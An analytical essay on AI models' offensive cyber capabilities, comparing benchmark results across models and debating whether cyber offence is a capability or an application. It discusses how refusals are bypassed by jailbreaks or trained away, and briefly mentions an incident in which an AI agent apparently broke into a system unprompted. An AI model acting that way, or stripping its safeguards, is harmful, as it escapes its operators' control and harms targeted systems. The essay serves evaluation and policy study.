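The Chinese company Z.ai tried a temporary version of trusted access. It had trained its model GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and in August 2026 it decided the model was too capable to release immediately. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of testing, during which only selected security partners had access. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. But CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, so the score doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was as good at building exploits.

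*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify them. Hosting companies can still add filters to the model, but anyone with enough computing power can run it without them.

Lawfare argued that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It argued that efforts to keep dangerous models from criminals will fail, and that improving the security of ordinary systems matters more than guardrails on a few closed models.

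The argument is persuasive about the long run, but in the short run closed models keep a lead that gives defenders some time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was released in June and Claude Opus 4.6 in February. If a gap of about four months is typical, restricting the best closed models delays wide access to their capabilities by about that long. That may be long enough for a large software maker with early access to repair many flaws, but it does little for organisations that install fixes slowly.

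## Whether offensive skill can be separated from coding skill

Filters and identity checks limit who can use a model's offensive skills. Developers would need them less if they could train a model that programs as well as the best ones but can't build exploits. Researchers can investigate whether this is possible by checking whether offensive scores rise and fall with general ability across many models, and by trying to change offensive skill or general ability without changing the other.

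### Comparing scores across models

Suppose four models score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a general test and 10, 30, 40 and 60 on a cyber test. The correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, is 0.99. The best-fitting line predicts a cyber score of 59 for a model with a general score of 70.

A fifth model might score 70 on the general test but only 30 on the cyber test, half the cyber score of an equally capable model. The correlation across all five models would still be 0.78. Someone who saw only the correlation might conclude that a model can't have one skill without the other, although the fifth model largely has the general skill without the cyber skill.

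Two quite different skills can also rise together because they have a common cause. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies, since both increase with age. Newer AI models usually get more computing power and better training, which would raise their scores on coding and hacking even if the two had little in common.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined each model's results on general benchmarks into a single capabilities score and compared it with results on safety benchmarks. These included WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. Measures of weaponisation risk had a significant negative correlation with it, as more capable models looked less safe because they knew more that could help an attacker. These results are now mostly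 of historical interest, because the models are old and WMDP tests knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

Tests that require models to act show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that success on capture-the-flag puzzles correlated strongly with general reasoning. But the exceptions, such as the fifth model above, are more informative than the correlation, and the best-documented ones come from Anthropic's 2026 models.

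### Where Mythos Preview's skills came from

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit flaws. They attributed these skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives much the same explanation and cites the model's record scores on coding tests.

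Mythos Preview improved on Claude Opus 4.6 much more at exploiting bugs than at causing crashes. Carlini and colleagues ran the models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program's execution, while Mythos Preview did so on ten targets. In Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 had built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181.

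A jump like this can happen without special training. Suppose an exploit takes six steps and a model succeeds at each with probability 0.6. It completes the whole exploit about 5 per cent of the time (0.6⁶). If better reasoning raises the probability at each step to 0.9, the model completes the exploit about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). Finding a crash takes fewer steps, so the same improvement would raise the crash-finding score much less.

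Anthropic's account is therefore plausible but unproven. A correlation between one model's coding scores and its exploits can't establish what caused the exploits. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out indirect training in security, because ordinary coding practice includes fixing bugs, and many bugs are security flaws. To test the explanation properly, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without any security-related material, which would be very expensive.

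The Firefox figure also comes almost entirely from attempts that relied on the same two bugs, according to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It could exploit four distinct bugs in all, whereas Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

Other tests suggest that the improvement was broad. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview did better than earlier models on ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also tested it on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. They used 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best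 model. These targets require different technical knowledge, so the improvement was probably not limited to a few techniques for attacking browsers.

### Epoch AI's review

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, collects the public evidence and combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

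Epoch AI had to estimate the benchmarks' real maximum scores. ExploitGym's creators told it that probably only 60 to 70 per cent of their vulnerabilities could lead to code execution, so it treated 65 per cent as a perfect score. This choice made little difference to the results.

Epoch AI also found a reason for the disagreement about Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early checkpoint, a copy saved during development, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

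The index supports the claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance, but it doesn't separate offence from general ability. One of its benchmarks tests only defence, and another tests how well models turn ordinary instructions into computer commands. Anthropic's index of general capability also rose faster than before with Mythos Preview, though how much faster depended heavily on the method. At least some of the seven-month lead in cyber therefore probably came from greater general capability.

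### Better at hacking without training for it

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a more useful comparison. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train this model on cybersecurity tasks. According to Quartz (2026), the company also withheld cyber-focused training from the previous model, Opus 4.8. The table shows both alongside Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and described as modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview.

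| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: full control of execution | 0 targets | 4 targets | 13 targets |
| Firefox engine: at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox engine: working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: working exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |

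The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is some of the best evidence that offensive skill comes with general skill. Anthropic didn't set out to make either model good at hacking, but Opus 5 wrote about 50 times as many working exploits on ExploitBench as Opus 4.8. Developers can't expect that avoiding cyber training will keep a model that codes well from becoming good at hacking.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 seem to show the opposite. On Anthropic's general index, they scored 162.1 and 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error, yet Mythos 5 was far better at finishing exploits. This is the same pattern as the fifth model in the example.

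One reason not to read too much into the gap is that a modest difference in skill could produce a large difference in finished exploits. If an exploit takes six steps, a model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time finishes 53 per cent of exploits, and one that succeeds 98 per cent of the time finishes 89 per cent. Those figures happen to be very close to the Firefox results, though real exploits don't consist of six equally hard steps.

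The general index may also miss the ability to finish long tasks, which matters for exploits and for much other work. Anthropic asked both models to run a 24-hour protein-design project, a task unrelated to hacking. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work, and delivered 17 designs in one run and none in the other. Writing an exploit can also take hours, so part of Opus 5's weakness there may be a general difficulty with long tasks.

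### Removing the skill

A model given no cyber training can still pick up the skill in other ways. A more direct approach is unlearning, which is extra training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. The WMDP Benchmark (2024) tests an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics while trying to preserve its handling of ordinary text.

On Zephyr-7B, a small model, the method reduced the score on WMDP's cyber questions from 44 to 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58 to 57 per cent. The method largely spared college-level computer science but removed much introductory knowledge of computer security, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

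Those results concern answers to questions. A model that has forgotten a fact about a type of flaw may still be able to read a program, notice that it handles memory unsafely and work out the consequences. Unlearning would have to damage that reasoning to stop the model from building exploits, but the same reasoning is useful for debugging.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, about a week after announcing Mythos Preview, it said in the launch announcement that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The announcement doesn't explain the method, and it gives no figures for how much cyber skill the model lost or how the attempt affected its other abilities.

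The test results give only a rough idea. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reports these figures from the system card:

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench puzzles | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox engine: partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given |
| Firefox engine: working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

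Opus 4.7 was a notably better programmer than Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic, yet three of its four cyber scores barely changed. This is consistent with a successful reduction in offensive skill, since better programming might otherwise have raised the scores. However, Cybench scores had little room to rise, and partial success on Firefox roughly doubled, which is hard to explain if offensive skill had shrunk.

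The apparent one-point drop on CyberGym from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is too small to interpret. Anthropic first published a score of 67 per cent for Opus 4.6 and later raised it to 74, a change much larger than the drop. Against the original score, Opus 4.7 would look six points better than Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.7 also had mixed results on two other benchmarks. On ExploitGym, it did worse than Opus 4.6, partly because it often gave up too early. If the reduction had an effect, it may have made the model less persistent without making it less skilled. On the smart-contract test, though, Cheng and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview that could exploit one of the contracts.

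To measure the reduction, Anthropic would need a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the same way but without the attempt to reduce cyber skill. The difference between the two models' cyber scores would be the reduction in cyber skill, and any difference between their coding scores would be the effect on coding skill. Without this comparison, nobody outside the company can tell whether the attempt worked.

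Whatever the effect was, it did not last into later models. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, without safeguards, was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, though still far behind Mythos Preview. Opus 5 closed much of the gap with Mythos Preview. Anthropic responded by giving Opus 5 nearly the same filters as its more restricted model Fable 5, which suggests the company did not think its choice of training had made Opus 5 safe enough.

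### Adding the skill

If extra security training made a model much better at hacking than its general ability would predict, offensive skill would be at least partly separate from general skill. Several companies have trained models for security work, but they rarely publish scores that isolate the effect of that training.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and the model narrowly beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym. The result appears to show a gain beyond GLM-5.3's general level, but it is weak evidence of which model would do better on a harder test. Epoch AI suspects that the best models had essentially saturated CyberGym by June, and Anthropic dropped it from the Opus 5 tests for that reason.

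When a specialised security model outperforms an ordinary one that still refuses offensive requests, most of the apparent gain may come from refusing less. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber answers far more offensive requests than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, but that measures willingness rather than skill. OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less.

Better training data probably contributed to a large gain reported by Irregular. On the hardest tier of its private single-skill tests, the leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60 per cent by late autumn. Irregular attributes the increase to stronger reasoning, better-curated data, and better software and tools around the models. It doesn't say how much each contributed, and the data may have been for coding in general.

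Mythos Preview's cyber skills improved a great deal between the early checkpoint and the April release, which suggests that developers can add a lot of skill late in development. But more training usually improves other abilities too, so this comparison can't show whether offensive skill is separable from coding skill. A fair test would start from two copies of one model, give only one of them security training, and remove the refusals from both.

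### Which skills come apart

Finding bugs looks like the hardest skill to separate from coding. Programmers have to spot mistakes to fix them, and a security flaw often looks like any other mistake until somebody works out what an attacker could do with it. Opus 5, which had no deliberate cyber training, found crashes almost exactly as often as Mythos 5. Both may have been near the highest achievable score, which could hide a real difference between them, but Opus 5 still improved greatly over Opus 4.8.

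It is less clear that Mythos Preview improved greatly at finding bugs. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations published 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. These increases coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model. Organisations may have found more flaws largely because they searched much harder.

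The software library curl provides a small check on this, since its maintainers had already used several AI tools to search the code for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. One heavily examined library isn't enough to settle the question, but if older models were already good at finding flaws, models had this skill well before they could reliably exploit what they found.

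Exploit building is therefore more separable from coding skill than bug finding is, at least for a time. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 was a strong programmer that could find many flaws but exploit almost none of them. A developer could have released it with little fear that it would write browser exploits on its own. By July, as a result of general progress, Opus 5 succeeded in about half of the Firefox attempts. The separation lasted only a few model generations, so it is only a temporary safeguard.

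Removing a model's ability to build exploits would also make it less useful to defenders. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's skill at exploits helps explain why it raised relatively few false alarms, because exploiting a suspected flaw shows that it is real. If a model lacked this skill, people would have to check more of the suspected flaws themselves.

The evidence on network operations is mixed. Anthropic's system card reports AISI's tests of an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges. AISI judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly secured networks from the inside. Opus 5 completed one range, The Last Ones, in eight of ten attempts. On Doing Life, a similar range with antivirus software and other basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average. Of the three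 models, only Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks with many connected stages, Opus 4.8 solved 24.4 per cent of the challenges, Opus 5 solved 33.7 per cent and Mythos 5 solved 47.0 per cent. The scenarios include simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the attacker, which may explain why the gap was wider than on AISI's ranges. But Anthropic used only nine challenges, so one or two of them could account for much of the difference.

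Taking over a network seems to depend heavily on the ability to manage long tasks. In late 2025, Irregular found that models were good at writing commands and reading logs but poor at keeping track of a whole network, recovering from errors and changing plans. Office work and software projects require the same planning and memory, so whenever developers improve AI agents, they are likely to make those agents better at attacking networks, even if they never train them on a network.

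There is no comparable evidence for malware. Beam's developers kept malware source code out of their training data, but they tested only vulnerability discovery, so their results don't show whether the model became worse at writing malware. Filtering seems unlikely to do much to stop a model from writing common types of malware, since the model could learn most of the techniques from lawful software.

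Evasion, or hiding from defenders, may be easier to separate from coding skill, because ordinary programs rarely need it. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but barely better at evasion, so general progress did not automatically bring a large improvement in evasion. Filtering material on evasion out of the training data might therefore reduce that skill with little harm to coding, but it would also make the model less useful to red teams and to analysts who must recognise hidden malware.

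## Whether cyber offence is a capability or an application

Models that get better at ordinary programming usually get better at breaking into computers too, even when their developers avoid training them for it. This could mean that cyber offence is just coding skill put to bad use, with no separate offensive capability to measure. If so, testing a model by itself is a poor way to find out how dangerous it is, because the test leaves out who will use the model and against whom.

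### What a capability is

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. They count a model as trying when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't assume that models have intentions. An evaluator can check whether a model is trying by changing the request.

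Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of the symbol. If the user had told it to answer 57 to everything, it would still answer 57 when asked for 24 + 34. Its original answer would then be correct by coincidence and wouldn't be evidence that it can add.

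To test whether a model can exploit flaws in document readers or has only memorised a published exploit, evaluators can move the flaw to another part of the program or reword the request. A model with the capability should write a different exploit when the flaw moves, and an equally good one when only the wording changes. A model that had memorised the exploit would fail once the flaw moved.

How often a model has to succeed depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, success in a single situation may be worrying enough. That seems right for exploitation, since an attacker who can try twenty times needs only one success.

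The definition also explains why evaluators turn safeguards off. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with the function that its trained parameters compute, and they treat prompts, tools and content filters as conditions around it. The model has the capability if, under at least some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A perfect filter would "mask" the ability without removing it, much as thick bubble wrap stops people from breaking a vase without making them weaker.

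Refusal training is different because it changes the model's parameters. Harding and Sharadin argue that it mostly makes the model try less often, and that the model is as likely as before to succeed when it does try. They point out that clever prompts get around such training and that a little further training undoes it.

A model's own abilities differ from what a person can do with its help. An inexperienced programmer might create malware with help from a model that couldn't create it alone. A capability evaluation would miss this, which is one reason to run uplift studies as well.

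### What an application is

An application adds a purpose, a target and an actor to a capability. The ability to write an exploit for a document reader is a capability. A gang that uses the exploit to steal an accountancy firm's tax records is applying that capability, and so is a tester hired by the firm who uses the same exploit to show that the software is unsafe.

The term "cyber offence" can describe either a capability or an application, which causes some of the confusion. "Offence" suggests an attacker and a victim, but cyber offence tests mostly measure skills.

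Safety engineers have a similar disagreement. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that their field traditionally assesses a system in its context of use, which they call "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, this context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. People who work on the safety of frontier models usually look "upstream", at dangers that don't depend on a particular use, such as whether a model can evade human control. They have little choice, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything its customers will do with it.

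### The argument for "application"

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context. In one of their examples, a phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many honest work emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which is not part of the model's input when it writes the email, so the only way to make the model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse all emails.

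They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, in places such as email scanners. They don't discuss whether cyber offence is a capability, and they speak of "offensive capabilities" themselves. But someone who wanted to show that cyber offence is only an application could build on their essay:

1. Capabilities differ by the skill a model uses, not by the end the skill serves.
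2. Exploiting flaws and writing malware use general coding skill.
3. What makes this work harmful lies outside the model.
4. The categories in capability evaluations should name something inside the model.

If all of this is true, cyber offence is a use of coding skill and doesn't belong on a list of capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor defend something close to the claim about harm, at least for misuse. The rest of the argument is a reconstruction, and they may well reject it.

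### Where the argument is weak

A model needs no extra skill to write the same program for a thief as for a legitimate user, so a new purpose doesn't create a new capability. But some skills, such as concealing who carried out an intrusion, have few uses apart from attacks. Classifying skills without regard to purpose would still leave a few that are offensive in practice.

Exploitation depends only partly on general coding skill. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had almost the same general ability, yet Mythos 5 finished far more exploits. Even if exploitation depended entirely on general coding skill, it could still be a capability. Harding and Sharadin give adding two-digit numbers as an example of a capability, though it is a small part of arithmetic. Similarly, a model either can or can't reliably write a working exploit for a modern browser, whatever else it uses the same skills for.

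The evidence gives less support to the idea that cyber offence is one capability. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did far better on Irregular's exploitation tests than on its evasion test. Cyber offence is better described as several capabilities, which people group together because attackers use them together.

When a person directs the model, harm depends on facts outside it. An exploit looks more harmful in itself than an email, since its function is to get an unauthorised result, but the owner of the machine may have asked for it. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected their essay on a similar point. They had listed sexual images made without consent as content that is harmful in any context, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nudity, because users lose much less than they would if all emails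 were blocked. Blocking all exploits probably falls between the two, since most people never need one but security testers need them constantly.

The claim that harm comes from outside the model is much weaker when the model acts by itself. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target or asked for the break-in. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* treats this as a general risk of deploying AI agents, which can be hijacked by outside attackers but can also act as threat actors themselves. When they do, the purpose comes at least partly from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and accept that their argument applies less strongly to other kinds of failure.

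There is also little reason to require a category to name something wholly inside the model, because people make categories to help with decisions. A poison warning on a bottle, for example, is useful even though whether the chemical is poisonous depends on the dose and on who swallows it.

CSIS defines a dangerous capability relationally, as a skill that materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. It compares the harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's existing money, expertise and access to a ladder, to which a model adds rungs. The same model may bring a well-equipped criminal group up to the gate but leave a novice far below it.

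The drawback of this definition is that nobody can tell from a model's test scores alone how dangerous it is. CSIS accepts this and wants evaluators to specify the actor, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes and which obstacles remain.

### Harmless settings and stolen weights

Shevlane and colleagues gave another reason for testing the model itself. In response to the EU's draft AI Act, which listed "high-risk" applications, they argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could be a risk even in a setting that seems safe. Suppose the accountancy firm uses a model to sort invoices. Someone who assessed only this application would check for misfiled invoices. But if the model can run commands and is good enough to take over a network, it could do far more damage by misunderstanding its task. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that people need tools for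 assessing both models and settings, and chose to write about models.

The case for testing the model is even stronger when other people may obtain its weights, the numbers that store what it has learnt. If a company publishes the weights or a thief copies them, the company can no longer control how those copies are used by filtering requests, checking identities or closing accounts, and whoever has the weights can train the refusals away. A measurement of what the model can do with its safeguards off would still be valid, but an assessment of the company's planned applications would be almost worthless.

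Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about published weights. They argue that if the defences have to be outside the model anyway, it may not matter much whether a release is open or closed. They want each case judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology. In 2024, they reported that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. That finding is too old to rely on, since a downloadable model has now taken over one of AISI's practice networks, but the comparison is still the right one to make.

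### One exploit for two clients

Suppose two people send a model the same prompt and receive the same exploit for a document reader. One maintains the software and wants to test a patch, and the other is a thief.

A capability assessor will correctly give the model the same score whether or not the client is a thief. On Harding and Sharadin's test, the flaw is relevant to the task and the client isn't, so changing the client should not change the exploit. But the score doesn't show that the thief used the exploit to commit a crime. Someone has to examine the purpose and the target to establish that, and neither can be determined from the exploit or the request.

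Whether anyone did wrong therefore depends on the application. But the developer has to prepare before either client writes, when it doesn't yet know what the applications will be and can measure only what the model could do for whoever asks.

### Two models, one of which refuses

Suppose two models each produce a working exploit in 80 of 100 attempts with their safeguards off. In ordinary use, one still succeeds 80 times and the other refuses every request. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the models have the same capability, but the second no longer tries to produce the exploit.

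If two models are equally skilled at cyber offence but only one refuses harmful requests, that one is clearly safer to offer as an online service, but both are equally useful to a thief who copies the weights and removes the refusals. The comparison changes because these are different applications of the same capability. Anthropic relies on a similar distinction when it offers one underlying model as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards.

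The example becomes harder if the model refuses so reliably that no prompt could ever get it to try. Harding and Sharadin admit that we would then want to say training had removed the ability, even though it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest a possible amendment requiring that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model, meaning that it has a real probability of taking that action. Under this amendment, a model that could never be made to help would lack the capability. This case is hypothetical so far, since some jailbreaks worked even on GPT-6 Astra.

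### Measuring what an attack costs

An evaluator assessing applications has to describe attackers and targets as well as score a model. Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, do this by estimating what attacks cost. They compare their method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. Their basket contains seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. For each type, evaluators identify the expensive phases, test whether a model could make them cheaper, and estimate the effect on the cost of the attack.

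To find the expensive phases, the researchers chose 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, such as Stuxnet and the WannaCry ransomware. Ten offensive security experts at Google each took two attacks and estimated the days of work and direct expenses that every phase would require if a colleague of median skill repeated the attack without AI. The researchers converted the working time into money using a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

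| Phase of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares are probably averages over all 13 attacks, because they add up to about 100 per cent and the share for exploitation is below the 10 per cent cutoff. The paper instead describes them as averages over the attacks in which a phase was a bottleneck.

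In this scheme, preparing an exploit or malware mostly falls under weaponisation. A model that halved the cost of weaponisation would make an average attack about 18 per cent cheaper, compared with less than 2 per cent for one that halved the cost of installation.

The cost estimates are rough. The last phase of an attack, actions on objectives, cost $525,000 on average in the attacks where it was a bottleneck, but only $16,500 if the SolarWinds attack of 2020 is excluded. Criminals may also work for much less than Google's staff, and famous attacks are not very representative of everyday crime.

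The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges that covered the bottlenecks, with at most 30 commands for each. The model solved 11. Its success rate was 40 per cent on operational security, 30 per cent on malware development, 11 per cent on reconnaissance and 6 per cent on exploitation. The researchers thought it did better at operational security because those challenges required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. Newer models have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so defenders who relied on these results would now focus on the wrong phases.

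The published results include success rates and a chart of where attack costs could drop, but no measured change in the cost of any attack, which the method is supposed to produce. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, describe the aim as helping defenders decide which defences they need and which to build first. Rough estimates may be good enough for that.

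### From capability to risk

Lower costs matter only if attackers take advantage of them. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) therefore divides risk into a specific way of misusing a model, how often attackers would do it, and how much harm would follow. A capability test helps estimate only how often attackers would misuse the model, and they will also consider whether it saves money, lets them attack more targets, is easy to use, and helps them get past defences. The harm depends on who the attackers are, whether the model makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people it enables to attack.

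The FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and models can write convincing phishing emails at almost no cost. An independent group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, tests of how convincing a model's emails are may measure the wrong skill.

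Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied their framework to everyday help through a chat window. They wrote 100 technical requests based on known attack techniques, in the neutral wording a system administrator might use. One example is how to wipe a disk beyond recovery, which protects privacy but is also something attackers do to their victims. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now obsolete. The models complied with 90 to 99 per cent of the neutral requests, and with 64 to 81 per cent of versions that revealed malicious intent. Between 33 and 55 per cent of the answers to the neutral requests were correct.

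Despite these capability results, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate. The models sped up known techniques a little, and attackers still needed technical knowledge to use the answers. They said they might worry more about a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training, because it could help novices more than expected.

Their ratings are judgements not based on a defined scale, so another analyst could rate the risk low or high on the same evidence. They also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening, and that broad testing is valuable as an early warning. They agree that their framework is incomplete, but reply that researchers can't study everything and have to set priorities. The objection looks stronger now than it did in 2025, because their rating depended on attackers needing technical knowledge,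 and by the spring of 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption.

### What a novice could do

RAND's trial for AISI, by Aguirre and colleagues, assessed one kind of actor, someone with limited skills and a chatbot. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift because the AI seemed to give people basic skills or the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but neither speedup was statistically significant. Refusals slowed participants down, and 40 per cent of those who met them had to follow up at least three times.

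Four of the same researchers soon repeated the challenges, replacing the human participants with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges even with AI. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same.

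That is plausible, but no novices took part in the new test. A beginner might not notice that a process had hung, and would have to find a target without a researcher's help. The models were also newer than those in the trial, and an agent that runs commands had replaced a chatbot that gives advice. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the agent software is a condition around the model, so the older models may already have had some of this ability but lacked the means to use it.

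One model also benefited from progress a different model had made on the same target, so at least one of the results may overstate what the model could do alone. Sperisen and colleagues take this as a warning that an AI agent may be able to continue where the last attacker left off if an organisation only partly cleans up after an intrusion. They also caution that the challenges had no active defenders, and that tests of offence alone leave out the help AI gives to defence.

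The two studies show how quickly an assessment of an application can go out of date. The researchers used the same challenges and had the same kind of person in mind, but better AI was enough to turn a reassuring result into a worrying one within a few months. Anyone who assesses applications therefore has to keep measuring capabilities as well.

Records of real misuse reduce the guesswork about what attackers want. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It reports patterns that challenge the traditional assumption that attackers who are more technically sophisticated, or use more techniques, are more of a threat. If this holds more widely, the sophistication of a model's attacks in tests will be a poor guide to the harm people do with it. However, the study covers only people Anthropic caught, and skilled attackers are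 presumably harder to catch.

### Which decisions each view suits

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that some safety measures belong at the level of the model, and others at the level of the surrounding system or the context of use. Assessments also belong at different levels.

A company deciding how well to protect a model's weights should base that decision on the model's capability. Thieves will choose their own applications and ignore the company's rules, so the model's behaviour with paying customers hardly matters. The company should use results from tests with safeguards off, and it needs them early, because someone could steal the model before its release.

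A company deciding how to release a model should start with the model's capabilities but should not base the decision on them alone. If it plans to publish the weights, it should assume that users will remove the refusals, and compare the model's abilities with those of models that anyone can already download. If it plans to offer an online service, it also needs to know what customers can do with the safeguards on. CSIS's questions about actors and bottlenecks are useful here.

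Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that developers would test for this honestly, because a company that builds a powerful attack test may have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use for hacking. They wanted outside groups to lead the testing instead. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, which suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor were too pessimistic, but outside tests are still valuable for the reason they gave.

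Decisions about individual users depend mostly on the application, so developers have begun to check identities and authorisation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misuse is easier to recognise afterwards, from an account with hundreds of requests, than from a single request as it arrives. However, an attacker may have finished by then.

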